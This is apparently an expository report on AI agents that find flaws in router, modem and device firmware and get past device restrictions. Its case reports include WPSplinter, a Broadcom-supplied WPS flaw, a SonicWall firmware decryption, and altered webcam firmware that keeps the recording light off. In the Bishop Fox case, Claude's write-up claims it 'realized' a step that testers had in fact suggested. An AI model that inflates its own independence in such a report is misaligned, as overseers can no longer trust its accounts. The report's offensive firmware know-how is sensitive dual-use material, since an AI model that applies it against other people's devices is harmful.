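# AI discovery of vulnerabilities in wireless hardware and firmware: the evidence, the misuse risk and the defensive value

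## Wireless devices, their restrictions and how flaws in them are found

Wi-Fi routers, phone modems and Bluetooth devices run on firmware, the software stored in a device that operates its hardware. Firmware can contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a device do what its owner or maker did not permit. Makers usually ship firmware only as compiled machine instructions, without the source code, and for years the few specialists who looked for vulnerabilities in it worked largely by hand. AI agents, which are language models that plan, use tools and act on the results over many steps, now do part of this work. In *FirmCure*, for example, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that gets router and camera firmware running on an ordinary computer, and used it to find five previously unknown vulnerabilities in commercial products.

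Defenders and attackers can use the same discovery. Someone who learns that a malformed message crashes a router can tell the maker, who then writes a fix, or can send the message to attack routers. Security researchers call such abilities dual use because finding the flaw takes the same work in either case. Defenders are also at a disadvantage, because a fix protects nobody until it reaches the devices in people's homes. The digital-rights group EFF observed in 2016 that router makers often neglect a device's firmware once it has left the factory.

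### The layers of a wireless device

The radio chip is the lowest layer of a wireless device. *Nexmon*, a 2017 paper by Schulz, Wegemer and Hollick, describes how Broadcom's Wi-Fi chips for phones handle a received frame (one unit of Wi-Fi traffic). Signal-processing circuits turn the radio wave into bits. A small real-time core then drops the frame, acknowledges it or passes it on, under tight time limits. The next layer up, still inside the Wi-Fi chip, is an ARM processor that runs the chip's main firmware. It manages joining and leaving networks and converts Wi-Fi frames into the Ethernet frames that the phone's operating system expects.

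Engineers call this design FullMAC. It saves battery because the phone's main processor can sleep while the chip handles routine traffic. The alternative, SoftMAC, leaves much of that work to the driver, the part of the operating system that controls the chip. So the code that handles a stranger's Wi-Fi frames may run on the chip in one device and in the operating system in another. For the cellular connection, phones have a separate processor, called the baseband or modem, with its own firmware.

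The operating system comes next, and a router adds a layer of web pages where the owner sets the password and other options. What people call "router firmware" is mostly these upper layers, typically a small Linux system with a web server. The firmware that controls the radio is separate and lower-level. Radio code, meaning code that processes signals received over the air, is therefore only part of the software in a wireless product, and a flaw in a router's web pages is not a flaw in its radio code.

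The difference matters because it affects who can reach each part. A device has to process some messages before it can authenticate the sender, so anyone in range can send them. One is the probe request, which is used to get information about a Wi-Fi router before connecting to it. *An ACL2s Interface to Z3* (2025) describes a project that tested physical routers using only probe requests. Phones are similarly exposed to rogue base stations, and *Semantics Over Syntax* (2026) deals with flaws in 5G modems that an attacker can reach before authentication. A router's administration pages, by contrast, can normally be reached only from within the network, unless the owner has opened them to the internet.

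A stranger within radio range cannot exploit every flaw in wireless code, so the danger to a victim varies. *InterceptFuzz* (2026) tested OpenThread, an implementation of the Thread protocol for home devices, where the attacker must already hold the network's shared key. Iooss and Campana began the study of Intel's Wi-Fi chips described in *Ghost in the Wireless, iwlwifi edition* after Campana used his phone to open a web page hosted on his laptop and the laptop lost its network connection. The chip's firmware had crashed, but this happened only while both devices were on the same access point. The flaw the two later used to run their own code on the chip was even harder for a stranger to exploit because it required control of the laptop's operating system.

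### Finding a flaw and lifting a restriction

People ask AI systems both to find vulnerabilities and to get past restrictions, and the two requests are easy to confuse. A restriction is a limit the maker builds into the device, such as signed firmware, a disabled radio function or a cap on transmit power. A vulnerability usually threatens the device's owner, whereas a restriction often limits what the owner can do, so the person trying to remove it may be the owner, whether or not the law allows it.

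Modifying a device's firmware sometimes requires finding a vulnerability first. Iooss and Campana noted that Broadcom neither signed nor encrypted its Wi-Fi firmware, so anyone could modify it without exploiting a flaw. Intel's chips check a digital signature and refuse altered firmware. To load modified firmware onto the Intel chips in their own laptops, Iooss and Campana had to find vulnerabilities in the signature check, which they then reported to Intel. They had already used a different flaw to run their own code on the older of the two chips, but they had no other way to do so on the newer one. A method that defeats this kind of check lets owners load experimental firmware, but it also lets intruders load malicious firmware.

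The best-documented reason for restrictions is radio law. Section 15.407 of the US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, covers devices in the 5 and 6 GHz Wi-Fi bands. It requires makers to stop third parties from reprogramming a device to operate outside its approved frequencies, power or modulation, and suggests electronic signatures as one way to do this. Makers must also ensure that the operator cannot switch off radar detection, which makes a router leave a channel within ten seconds of sensing a radar.

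These duties can lead makers to restrict more than the radio. In 2016 the US communications regulator, the FCC, fined the router maker TP-Link $200,000 for selling models with a user setting that raised power above approved levels on certain restricted channels, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. The title of CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty* (2016) indicates that the setting was a country code. TP-Link had also started to lock out all third-party firmware, in response to FCC guidance that seemed to encourage this. Under the settlement, it agreed to allow such firmware again. EFF welcomed this for security reasons, because volunteer projects often patch routers that makers have abandoned, but it worried that makers would now lock the low-level radio firmware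 instead.

Safety is a related reason, since a radio operating outside its limits can drown out other people's signals, including emergency calls. Makers also have commercial reasons. Disabling functions in software lets them sell the same hardware at several prices (product segmentation), and encrypted firmware is harder for competitors to copy. Some missing functions are hardly deliberate restrictions. Monitor mode, which lets a chip receive all Wi-Fi traffic in range, is technically possible on FullMAC phone chips, but Schulz, Wegemer and Hollick (2016) found in *NexMon* that phone firmware generally did not implement it.

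Network researchers want monitor mode together with frame injection, the ability to send arbitrary Wi-Fi frames, because most tests of a Wi-Fi device consist of sending it something unexpected and watching the response. Vanhoef, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Testing and Improving the Correctness of Wi-Fi Frame Injection*, tested network cards that researchers commonly use and found that the cards or their drivers overwrote parts of injected frames, sent them in the wrong order or silently dropped them. A test script would then report a vulnerable phone as safe because the frame needed to reveal the flaw had not arrived as intended. After correcting the faults, the team repeated tests for two known families of Wi-Fi flaws and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in three smartphones.

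*A Software-Defined Testbed for Quantifying Deauthentication Resilience in Modern Wi-Fi Networks* (2026) measured how networks respond to injected frames that tell devices to disconnect. Open networks and those with older security modes remained highly vulnerable unless they protected their management frames. Administrators can use this test to find the weakness in their own networks, but attackers can inject the same frames into someone else's network to deny service.

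### bcmon, Nexmon and a jammer

People were lifting these limits by hand long before language models could help. *Wardriving from your pocket* (Ildis, Ofir and Feinstein, 2013) describes the bcmon project, in which three researchers set out to add monitor mode to the Broadcom chips in Android phones. The firmware file on the phone lacked about 67% of the functions that the code called. The missing functions were in permanent memory inside the chip, so the team first had to find a way to read it. They then worked out by trial and error, with many crashes, where the chip turned Wi-Fi frames into Ethernet frames and how to intercept them before that point. They also had to write their own tools for patching and tracing the firmware. They got both monitor mode and frame injection working, and counted about a hundred Android devices that used the three chips they supported.

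Nexmon, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, built on that work and on a similar project called monmob. Its first version brought monitor mode to the Nexus 5 phone. By 2017 it was a general framework for modifying Broadcom firmware in the C programming language rather than in machine-level code, and it supported five chips found in phones and in the Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer. In a harmless demonstration, a modified Wi-Fi chip answered network test messages itself, which cut the response time about ninefold. The firmware in these chips also enforces rules on radio use by checking the list of permitted channels and the limit on transmit power, and Schulz and colleagues showed that a patch could change both.

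In the same year, members of the group used Nexmon to turn a Nexus 5 into a jammer that transmitted interference only when it detected a frame it was meant to block (Schulz, Gringoli and colleagues, *Massive Reactive Smartphone-Based Jamming using Arbitrary Waveforms and Adaptive Power Control*). It could run for more than 29 hours on battery. Their stated purpose was "friendly jamming", for instance to shield old industrial equipment that cannot defend itself. They also warned that an attacker who took over hundreds of phones could jam Wi-Fi across wide areas. For a public demonstration, Schulz, Deligeorgopoulos and colleagues (2017), in *DEMO*, fixed the device addresses in the app so that users could not simply turn it on other networks. This was a sensible precaution, but it restricted only the app. The underlying framework was open source, and the skill needed to use it was the main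 protection for other people's networks.

### How analysts read and test firmware

That skill lay in four methods, which agents now use as well. Static analysis means examining code without running it, either by reading it or by using programs that search for suspicious patterns, such as copying data without checking its length. It requires only the firmware file. *FlexEmu* (2025) attributes the method's popularity to the difficulty of running firmware, and identifies its persistent weakness as false positives, which are reported vulnerabilities that turn out not to be real. For example, code in one function can look dangerous even though an earlier check in another function has made it harmless. Static analysis can also take work to start, because build tools commonly remove function names and the description of the memory layout before the firmware ships. The analyst is left with a block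 of bytes and has to work out what kind of processor it is for, where in memory it loads and where execution begins.

A decompiler turns compiled code back into something close to readable source code, but it cannot restore the names and comments that the build removed. For their first version of Nexmon, Schulz and colleagues recovered names from error messages left in the firmware, many of which mentioned the function they came from. They then compared the result with an openly published Broadcom driver that shared much of the firmware's code. If a chip uses an unusual processor, there may be no decompiler for it. Intel's Wi-Fi chips use an instruction set called ARCompact, which Iooss and Campana identified with a tool that guesses instruction sets and confirmed from a licence file in Intel's Windows driver package. They found the existing disassembler too crude, so they added support for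 the processor to Ghidra, a free decompiler. They also noted that little published research existed on Wi-Fi firmware outside Broadcom's, which seems to be partly because people studied the chips that were easiest to open.

Fuzzing is running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. It works best when the tester can try thousands of inputs a second, notice each failure and restart from a clean state, all of which are difficult on physical wireless devices. In the router project mentioned above, the testers could only send probe requests and watch whether the router stayed available. *ARIstoteles* (2026), whose experiments date from around 2021, fuzzed the iPhone program that exchanges messages with the modem but is not itself radio code. No available emulator supported the iPhone's cellular hardware, so the work had to run on a real phone. The testers could neither scale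 up nor reset the system's state there, and the modem kept inserting its own messages into the test, but bugs found on real hardware are more realistic.

A crash is a vulnerability only if an attacker could cause it. *InterceptFuzz* found crashes in the Wi-Fi and LTE code of ns-3, a network simulator for researchers, but did not count them as vulnerabilities in practice because nobody runs ns-3 on a real device. Any count of AI-found bugs in radio protocols likewise needs to separate those an attacker could trigger from the rest.

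Emulation runs firmware on an ordinary computer that imitates the device's hardware, instead of on the device itself. Imitating the hardware is difficult because firmware constantly reads from and writes to sensors, timers and radio circuits, which are often undocumented, as *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) points out. Analysts can pass those requests on to a real device, which is accurate but slow, or guess the responses. In *SoK*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2026) measured how well guessing works. They assembled 4,571 firmware samples for a common family of small processors, reviewed 24 published tools and ran those they could. Only 1,580 samples (34.5%) could be fuzzed by at least one tool. On those, the fuzzers exercised about 10% of the code on average and produced many false crashes.

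Those samples were microcontroller firmware in general, and the study left out tools made for phone modems, which have a similar problem. *Operator, can you hear me?* (2026), which presents the first emulation of modems from the chipmaker UNISOC, reviews earlier attempts. One tool emulated only selected functions, so it could not test code that depends on what happened earlier in a connection. FirmWire was the first to start up a complete modem system, but it had to switch off the parts that crashed for lack of hardware. Testers then had to pass messages directly to the protocol code instead of sending them along the route a real signal would take.

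All this made the work slow. Much of the time went into identifying processors, naming functions and getting programs to start, rather than into spotting flaws. For Linux-based router firmware, for example, the widely used emulation tool FirmAE relied on five repair strategies that its designers had derived from 437 firmware images. When a new image failed in some other way, the tool stopped and a person took over. In one TP-Link camera, a service waited indefinitely for a file that never appeared under emulation. Creating the file was enough to get the service running, but someone had to find the cause first.

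Hong and colleagues gave this chore to language-model agents. Their system reads the firmware's start-up scripts, tries to boot it, diagnoses each failure from the output and applies a repair before trying again. On 21 images from ten makers, it got every one to open a network port and 19 (90.5%) to respond properly to requests. It also reproduced all ten known vulnerabilities that the team chose as a check. The sample is small and covers network services such as web administration, but no radio code. Still, this sort of improvised repair made up a large part of the expert labor in that branch of firmware analysis.

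### Three grades of autonomy

Researchers and companies use "autonomous" to describe work with very different amounts of human involvement. That involvement affects how much a discovery costs and who else could repeat it. Three grades of autonomy are enough to distinguish the cases.

An assistant helps with parts of a job that a person carries out. The person runs the tools, pastes in a decompiled function, asks what it does and decides what to look at next. The Nexmon team would have been using an assistant if it had asked a chatbot to suggest names for unknown functions.

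A supervised agent runs the tools itself and reacts to the results over many steps, but a person guides it. That person may correct a wrong assumption, end an unproductive line of investigation or reconnect a device that has stopped responding.

An unattended agent receives a target and a goal, then works without human intervention until it finishes or gives up. An agent still gets this grade if people choose its target and check its findings afterwards. Both tasks can take real expertise, as can building the agent framework, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, roles and checks.

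The grade describes a task rather than a model. FirmCure is designed to run unattended for emulation, where the system can check whether a service responds. The discovery of its five new vulnerabilities was not unattended, because somebody still had to choose what to test and judge whether a failure mattered. Physical hardware lowers the grade further. An agent can restart an emulated router any number of times, but to restart a real one it needs a remotely controlled power switch or a person in the room.

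## Case reports of agents finding flaws in Wi-Fi routers

At the Hexacon conference in Paris on 16 October 2026, the Belgian security researcher Quentin Kaiser presented a flaw in the Wi-Fi code of millions of routers. He had found it with the help of AI agents. An attacker within radio range can use it to run their own code on a router without knowing the Wi-Fi password. Kaiser named the flaw WPSplinter, according to TechSpot's *Millions of routers can be hijacked over Wi-Fi* (2026). He described it in detail in *One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers* (2026). It is one of the best-documented cases of agents helping to find a serious flaw in radio code used in homes.

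### WPSplinter

The flaw is in Broadcom's code for Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS), a feature that lets a new device join a network without anyone typing the password. The router must process setup messages before it can authenticate the sender. Broadcom's code incorrectly reassembles messages that arrive in fragments, which lets an attacker corrupt the router's memory (The Hacker News, *Unpatched Broadcom Wi-Fi Flaw Lets Attackers in Range Run Code as Root*, 2026). Kaiser developed one method for reading the router's memory and another for running code on it.

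Broadcom supplies this code to router makers for use with its chips, so one mistake reached the products of dozens of companies. Kaiser traced it back to at least 2010. The radio code seems to run in the router's main software, not inside the radio chip. Broadcom advised router makers to switch to hostapd, an ordinary Linux program that does the same job.

Kaiser showed working attacks on two home gateways, the combined modem and router that an internet provider supplies. On an Orange Belgium gateway made by Askey, his code read the Wi-Fi password from the stored settings and sent it back by radio. He then used the password to join the network, which confirmed that it was correct and that the gateway was still working. On a Proximus gateway made by Sagemcom, he opened a remote command line that ran entirely over Wi-Fi. He also found the flaw exploitable on gateways from VOO, making three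 of Belgium's four large providers affected. The fourth, Telenet, may also have affected models, but Kaiser could not get one.

Lazzaroni (2026) explains in *Un pirate peut prendre le contrôle de votre Livebox ou box SFR* that the attacker has to be within radio range, for instance in the street, a neighbouring flat or a car park. Better antennas extend the range. Some press reports described this as remote hacking, which could wrongly suggest an attack over the internet.

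Kaiser also estimated how many Belgian homes have an affected gateway.

| Provider | Subscribers | Estimated affected gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Proximus | 2,318,000 | 850,000 |
| VOO (older equipment) | about 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Orange Belgium | about 547,000 | 210,000 |
| Telenet | about 1,758,000 | unknown |

He called this "napkin math" and had "medium confidence" in the numbers. He worked from the Belgian telecoms regulator's data and the providers' announcements over the years about their models. For VOO, he assumed that every customer on the older equipment had an affected model, while for Proximus and Orange Belgium he put the share at a little under 40%. The three estimates add up to 1.56 million. *Ces box Orange et SFR peuvent se faire pirater à distance* (Bayard, 2026) gives a figure of up to 1.5 million devices for Belgium, which is presumably the same estimate rather than a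 separate count.

There is less evidence from other countries. According to Lazzaroni, measurements in Paris identified Orange's Livebox 5 and SFR's Box Plus as unpatched. Kaiser's figure of millions worldwide depends on how widely Broadcom's code has spread. The Hacker News noted that his list of affected products mixes confirmed and unconfirmed entries. Some entries are based on an automated check that can only classify a device as "likely vulnerable". The attack certainly works on the gateways he tested, but the Belgian total is a reasonable guess and the worldwide total is a less certain one.

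Kaiser's agents helped rediscover a flaw that Broadcom already knew about but the public did not. Broadcom told Kaiser that it had known about the flaw since 2018 and had also heard about it from other outsiders. It says it fixed the flaw that year, but the fix never reached the routers (Amir, 2026, *A 16-year-old bug could be putting millions of routers at risk*). Someone had therefore found the flaw years before language models could do this kind of work. This hardly matters to a gateway's owner, but it means that WPSplinter is not an example of a flaw that people could not have found.

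### The experiment on a Netgear modem

*AI Assisted Vulnerability Research on Embedded Targets*, which Kaiser wrote in July 2026, gives the best description of how he works with agents. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, summarised it on 20 July. In the experiment, an AI agent reverse engineered the firmware of a Netgear cable modem, identified vulnerabilities and developed working exploits against the physical device.

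Before the agent started, Kaiser gave it access to the hardware, connected it to the decompiler Ghidra, set up debugging so that it could see what happened inside the modem when something failed, and supplied guidance specific to the target. Each of these steps takes specialist knowledge. According to PentesterLab, an embedded-device researcher may have to obtain the right hardware, extract the firmware, identify an unfamiliar processor, connect to the device's serial port and build or adapt a debugging environment before research can begin. PentesterLab considered this stage difficult to automate.

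The agent took over much of the analysis that followed. In this kind of research, a person loads modified firmware, waits for the device to restart, reconnects the debugger, collects the logs and repeats the sequence after each change, and it is easy to make mistakes. An agent that keeps track of the device's state and runs these steps reliably saves a lot of time, even if it contributes no original ideas about where to look for flaws.

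PentesterLab argued that this makes more research worthwhile, even though getting started takes as much effort as before. Once a researcher has a modem connected and ready for debugging, each further line of investigation takes little effort, so it becomes worthwhile to examine more devices and to keep going after finding the first flaw. PentesterLab also pointed to a case in web-caching software, where one AI agent missed a bug and another found it but dismissed it as a crash the software could recover from. Further investigation showed that the bug could be used to capture other people's requests. If following such leads takes little effort, researchers will learn more often how serious a flaw is.

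The experiment probably overlapped with the discovery of WPSplinter. Kaiser first reported the flaw to Broadcom on 18 July, two days before PentesterLab's summary. That report covered the older chips found in cable modems, and his list of affected products includes two Netgear modems. He sent a second report, on newer chips that run Linux, on 27 July. If the two pieces of work are connected, an expert had done preparatory work before an agent searched for WPSplinter.

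The agent was most likely supervised, given how much Kaiser had told it about the modem. PentesterLab's summary concentrates on the preparation, so it is unclear how often he stepped in once the agent was running, and therefore how closely he supervised it.

### A week instead of months

Kaiser wrote that he could have done the WPSplinter research by himself, but that it "would have taken me months to get there". With frontier AI models, it took him less than a week. This speedup is the most striking claim in the case and the hardest to check, because he did the research only once and the time it would have taken without AI is his own estimate.

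Kaiser's earlier work shows some of what manual analysis involves. *VOOdoo*, published in March 2021, describes his analysis of a Netgear modem that VOO supplied to its customers. Netgear did not publish the firmware, so he opened the case and connected to a port on the circuit board. His attempts to copy the firmware kept failing because the modem was printing log messages into the same channel. After he solved this, a full copy took around seven hours.

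The firmware turned out to be one large block of code without function names, running on eCos, a small operating system for embedded devices. Kaiser's first plan for navigating it failed. After "a rather long week-end" he wrote to Lyrebirds, a group that had earlier found a flaw called Cable Haunt in similar modems. They explained why the plan could not work on eCos and how to recognise common functions by their position and by how often other code used them, advice he called a game changer.

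He began that project during the pandemic and reported the results to VOO in June 2020, so it took a few months at most. He found that someone in radio range could work out the modem's default Wi-Fi password, and that its web administration pages contained memory errors. *A Clockwork Orange*, published in April 2021, describes his similar work on a modem from Orange Belgium. He also published all his eCos research on a public website.

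Several of the same models appear in the 2026 research.

| Model and provider | In the 2021 reports | In the 2026 research |
|---|---|---|
| Netgear CG3700B (VOO) | Kaiser analysed it by hand | Affected (listed as CG3700) |
| Netgear CG3100 (VOO) | He added it after a former customer wrote to him | Affected |
| Technicolor TC7210 (VOO) | VOO supplied it, but he chose the Netgear | Affected |
| Askey TCG300 (Orange Belgium) | He analysed it by hand | Affected (listed as TCG3000, probably the same model) |
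| Sagemcom BBOX3V+ (Proximus) | Not covered | Affected |

The overlap extends beyond brand names, as the CG3700B runs eCos on a BCM3383, one of the Broadcom chips on Kaiser's 2026 list. By the time he gave an agent a Netgear modem, he had known for five years how to extract the firmware from such devices, how eCos is organised and what a crash looks like on them. InfoconDB's *Quentin Kaiser*, an entry in a database of conference talks, describes him as a researcher at the ONEKEY Research Lab who specialises in exploiting embedded devices and automating the search for bugs in large firmware.

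This rules out a simple comparison between the few months in 2020 and the week in 2026, because Kaiser learned a great deal in between, and that must account for some of the difference. His own claim is more careful, because it compares the same expert in 2026 with and without AI, and his experience helps in both cases. But the week applies to somebody with that experience, and a newcomer with the same model might need far longer or get nowhere. The agent may also have benefited from Kaiser's eCos research, which had been public since 2021. The model could have learned from it in training, or he could have put the relevant parts into his guidance.

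Another account of manual work on Broadcom Wi-Fi firmware gives some support to his estimate of months, at least for someone still learning the work. Quarkslab's *reverse engineering broadcom wireless chipsets* describes an internship at the French security company spent obtaining, reverse engineering and fuzzing the firmware, which uncovered a few new vulnerabilities.

Kaiser had already taken the CG3700B apart by hand and reported flaws in its web pages and default passwords, but WPSplinter came to light only when he returned with agents. His attention in 2020 was largely on the web pages, so it would be wrong to say that he had looked for WPSplinter and missed it. His experience also suggests that a researcher's choice of where to spend limited time matters less when an agent can work through unfamiliar code with little effort.

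People still find flaws of this type without any reported help from AI. ThaiCERT's *Broadcom Wi-Fi Chipset Vulnerability Allows Disruption of 5 GHz Networks* (2026) describes one in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software that the security company Black Duck discovered while testing ASUS routers. An attacker in range, again without the password, could disconnect everyone from the router's 5 GHz network and keep them off it, which is less serious than running code on the router.

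Agents plausibly saved Kaiser a lot of time, but how much is unknown, and people who have not spent years on the same family of modems may not see the same benefit.

### The TOTOLINK T10

In 2025 the developers of PRIZM ZERO, an automated tool for finding vulnerabilities, tested it on the TOTOLINK T10, a cheap home router in which another researcher had just published five flaws. They wanted to see whether the tool would find the same five, and hoped it would find others. The five published flaws were all in the program that handles requests from the router's web administration pages. Some concern Wi-Fi settings, such as the name of a mesh network, but an attacker reaches them by submitting a web form and not by radio, so the study provides no evidence about radio code.

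PRIZM ZERO first runs static-analysis scripts that search the compiled program for suspicious patterns. An AI agent then examines each finding, with tools for reading the compiled code and following data from one function to another, and gives it a confidence score. A last step merges duplicates. On the T10, the scripts produced 236 findings, the agent's review reduced them to 99, and merging left 35 for people to check.

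The final list included four of the five published flaws. The tool correctly omitted the fifth, which was not in the firmware version the developers had downloaded. The developers checked all 35 findings by hand and judged 27 to be real and eight to be false positives.

That proportion slightly overstates the tool's usefulness, because some of the bugs counted as "real" hardly matter to an attacker. Two of the 27 could crash the program but were of little interest, and the developers marked another eight as constrained, meaning that an attacker could trigger them only under particular conditions, if at all. In one of these eight, the program read up to 1,023 bytes into a space meant for 64, but the data came from the router's own operating system, where an attacker would have little chance of changing it. The agent itself had noticed this and lowered the severity from high to low. Leaving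 out these ten gives 17 useful findings out of 35, or about half.

At least 11 of those 27 flaws were not new either. They already had public identifiers, some of them several years old, but TOTOLINK had not patched them even in its latest firmware. The developers suspected that people had already reported some of the others too, in descriptions too vague to match.

They also acknowledged that the tool might have missed flaws. The merging step had sometimes treated two different flaws in the same function as one and discarded the one that gave an attacker a more direct route. They could not reliably tell how many real flaws the agent had discarded in narrowing 236 findings to 99. The survival of four known flaws is encouraging, but four is too few to estimate how many were lost, and these were simple mistakes of a kind that the scripts looked for.

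The TOTOLINK device was an easier target than Kaiser's modem. Anyone can download its firmware from TOTOLINK's website and unpack it with a standard tool, and the developers could test the results in emulation. They expected to find flaws because the device had a poor security record. The agent also had a narrower job, since the scripts had already identified where to look.

### A home gateway, a rack of devices and a travel router

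Most write-ups include little about failed attempts, but *Greenwave C4000XG Root Exploit* describes several. Its author examined a home gateway with Anthropic's model Claude and eventually found a flaw in the code that lets an internet provider manage the device remotely, not in the radio code. Before that, they had tried to break out of the limited administrator account, but it had no privileges they could build on. They had also tried a known Linux kernel flaw, which this kernel's limits on program size ruled out. Their attempt to inject commands through the web diagnostics failed because the diagnostics never passed anything to a command line. The author called this a partial list.

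The security researcher Peter Geissler has tried to work on many devices at once. OrangeCon's *0days on a Shoestring* (2026), the announcement of a June conference talk, describes how a single engineer took a few months to build a "semi-autonomous" system for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in networked consumer electronics. According to the announcement, anyone can point Claude at a device and ask for new flaws, but this does not scale and will probably give poor results. The talk's central question was what it would take to attack 20 devices in parallel.

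Hardware was a large part of Geissler's solution. *Hacking embedded systems using cheap hardware and LLMs*, which recommends his presentation, lists routers, printers, cameras and electric-car chargers among the targets and says the talk explains how to build a lab for working on such devices remotely. An AI model designed a 3D-printable rack for the lab's small computers from two short prompts. Such a lab removes one of the main reasons for keeping a person in the room with the devices. Geissler's system covers consumer electronics in general, so it is more useful as evidence of how people organise this work than as evidence about Wi-Fi.

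OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference in December 2026 that the company's security model, GPT-6.2 Cyber, had broken into his travel router within hours, then written a fix and uploaded it, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Will Scan Device Firmware for Hidden Flaws*. Brockman was announcing a service that will look for vulnerabilities in compiled firmware. The other cases make his story plausible, and it is an example of dual use, since the model attacked and repaired the same device. But a company's remark about a product it is about to sell is weak evidence until someone publishes which router it was, what the flaw was and how much help the model had.

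### What a single case can establish

Kaiser's attack on the Orange gateway ended with him connected to its network, which leaves little doubt that the flaw is real and serious. This one well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can help find such a flaw. It is harder to tell how much the agent contributed, because Kaiser picked the target, prepared the tools and wrote the guidance, and there was no second attempt without them for comparison.

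Cases also give a rough idea of how much work it takes to find a flaw, but only for attempts that worked. Suppose twenty researchers each spend a week with an agent on a different router, and one of them finds a flaw. That person gives a talk about a discovery that took a week, and the other nineteen have nothing to present. Finding that flaw took twenty weeks of work in total, but the public hears about only one of those weeks. Nobody can tell from published successes whether one attempt in twenty succeeds or one in two. The dead ends described in the Greenwave case do not help to estimate this, because they come from a project that eventually succeeded.

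The choice of targets also biases these reports. The PRIZM ZERO developers picked a router with a bad reputation, and Kaiser returned to a family of modems that he had already broken into by hand. Both choices are reasonable for finding vulnerabilities, but the results are weak evidence of how an agent would do on a recent router from a company that fixes its flaws promptly. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to choose the devices before knowing which ones an agent can find flaws in, and report every run, including those that find nothing.

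## Case reports of AI getting past restrictions built into devices

Owners and researchers also use AI agents to get past restrictions such as encrypted firmware, signature checks and locked settings. Success is easier to confirm here than in a search for vulnerabilities, because researchers can check whether a file decrypts or a device accepts altered firmware. The AI's contribution is harder to judge, because people had already bypassed some of these restrictions by hand and several of the devices had almost no protection.

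### Encrypted firmware

*Cracking Firmware with Claude*, by the security-testing company Bishop Fox, describes a test on firmware from the firewall maker SonicWall. SonicWall encrypts some of its firmware in a proprietary format, mainly to stop researchers and competitors from reading the code. One of Bishop Fox's senior researchers had already worked out by hand how to decrypt it. His colleagues gave the problem to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, to see how much of that work a model could repeat. The target was a virtual appliance, a firewall that runs as software on an ordinary server, so the case involves no radio code.

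The testers gave Claude the encrypted file, a decompiler it could operate, and a one-line instruction to decrypt the file. They also supplied the decrypted files from a different version of the product, which had to include the means of decryption because the appliance must decrypt the updates it installs. The testers acknowledged that the task would have been impossible without these files, but considered them a fair starting point because a determined attacker would obtain a copy early on.

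Claude recognised the type of encryption from the raw bytes. It found no key in the encrypted file, so it used the decompiler to trace how the appliance handled updates. This led it to Vault, the appliance's key-storage program. Vault protects its master key by splitting it into shares, several of which are needed to rebuild it. SonicWall had left enough shares on the appliance in readable form to do this. Claude rebuilt the master key without help, using a kind of arithmetic in which one wrong constant ruins the result.

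Claude then got stuck twice. It repeatedly tried to reproduce Vault's internal encryption, until the testers suggested running the copy of Vault that came with the appliance. This let Claude extract the private key it needed, but the next decryption step also failed. A tester asked whether it had tried different hash functions, a setting that step depends on. Changing the hash function produced an ordinary archive containing the complete appliance, which confirmed that the decryption had worked.

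Bishop Fox described Claude's performance as "senior-level skill, junior-level autonomy". Claude's knowledge of the mathematics and the software matched an experienced researcher's, but Claude did not reliably detect when an approach had failed. The testers compared their role to supervising a junior colleague, except that they never had to teach Claude anything. Claude was a supervised agent by the grades of autonomy used earlier.

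The company published Claude's write-up alongside its own analysis and called the write-up faithful, but the two accounts disagree about the most important step. Claude wrote that it "realized" it could run Vault, while the testers wrote that they had suggested it. The testers' analysis is also slightly inconsistent, because it describes two interventions but in places mentions only a single human question. Anyone who read only Claude's account would have overestimated how independently it worked. This is a reason to be careful with other case reports, since agents now write much of the documentation for such projects.

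The test also repeated earlier work by the testers' own researcher, so they knew that a solution existed and that it was worth persisting. They had published that work, and Claude may have encountered it in training. Claude's prolonged difficulty with Vault suggests that it was not simply recalling the answer, but exposure to the work could still have helped it choose a direction. The testers estimated that the job, which had taken a senior researcher several days, now took a few sessions of light supervision. This estimate, like Kaiser's week, comes from a single successful attempt.

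Decrypting firmware lets someone read the code and start searching for vulnerabilities, whether to report them or use them, but it does not in itself break into anything. Encryption that depends on a key stored in every copy of the product delays this search, and an AI agent shortens the delay.

### Five devices on a desk

*Everything I own, owned*, published in August 2026, covers devices people keep at home. Its author is a security engineer at Amazon, according to TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus*. In the evenings over two weeks, the engineer used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, to examine five devices within arm's reach.

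The engineer usually gave Claude the device's firmware and the maker's update program, and attached the device to the computer. For the microphone, Claude itself found the maker's update server and downloaded the firmware. Claude had broad instructions to document the firmware, work out how updates are installed and protected, write its own update tool and look for hidden functions. At this stage it could interact with the device only in ways that changed nothing. The engineer then chose what to pursue.

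| Device | Claude's working time | Prompts | Protection against altered firmware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 Link webcam | 3.7 hours | 33 | Checksum only | Altered firmware kept the recording light off |
| ASUS PG42UQ monitor | 1.2 hours | 13 | Checksum only | Claude found how to remove an unwanted message, but the engineer has not installed the change |
| Shure MV7 microphone | 4.2 hours | 32 | No real protection | Claude built a control page for hidden functions |
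| Elgato Cam Link 4K video adapter | 1.5 hours | 10 | None | Claude produced a working update tool |
| Elgato Key Light Mini | 2.4 hours | 10 | Digital signature | The light accepted altered firmware |

Claude worked for about 13 hours in total and received 98 prompts, some of which only told it to keep going. The engineer took these figures from the session records, so they are more reliable than an estimate from memory. They exclude the time the engineer spent reading results and handling the devices.

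Four of the five devices connect by USB and had nothing that a security specialist would consider a real protection. A checksum is a number calculated from a file to reveal accidental damage, and anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one. Owners had been kept out by the effort of understanding an undocumented device, which is much less worthwhile for a webcam than for a firewall. Claude did that work easily, so these four cases are good evidence about how much effort reverse engineering takes, but poor evidence about an agent's ability to defeat a serious protection.

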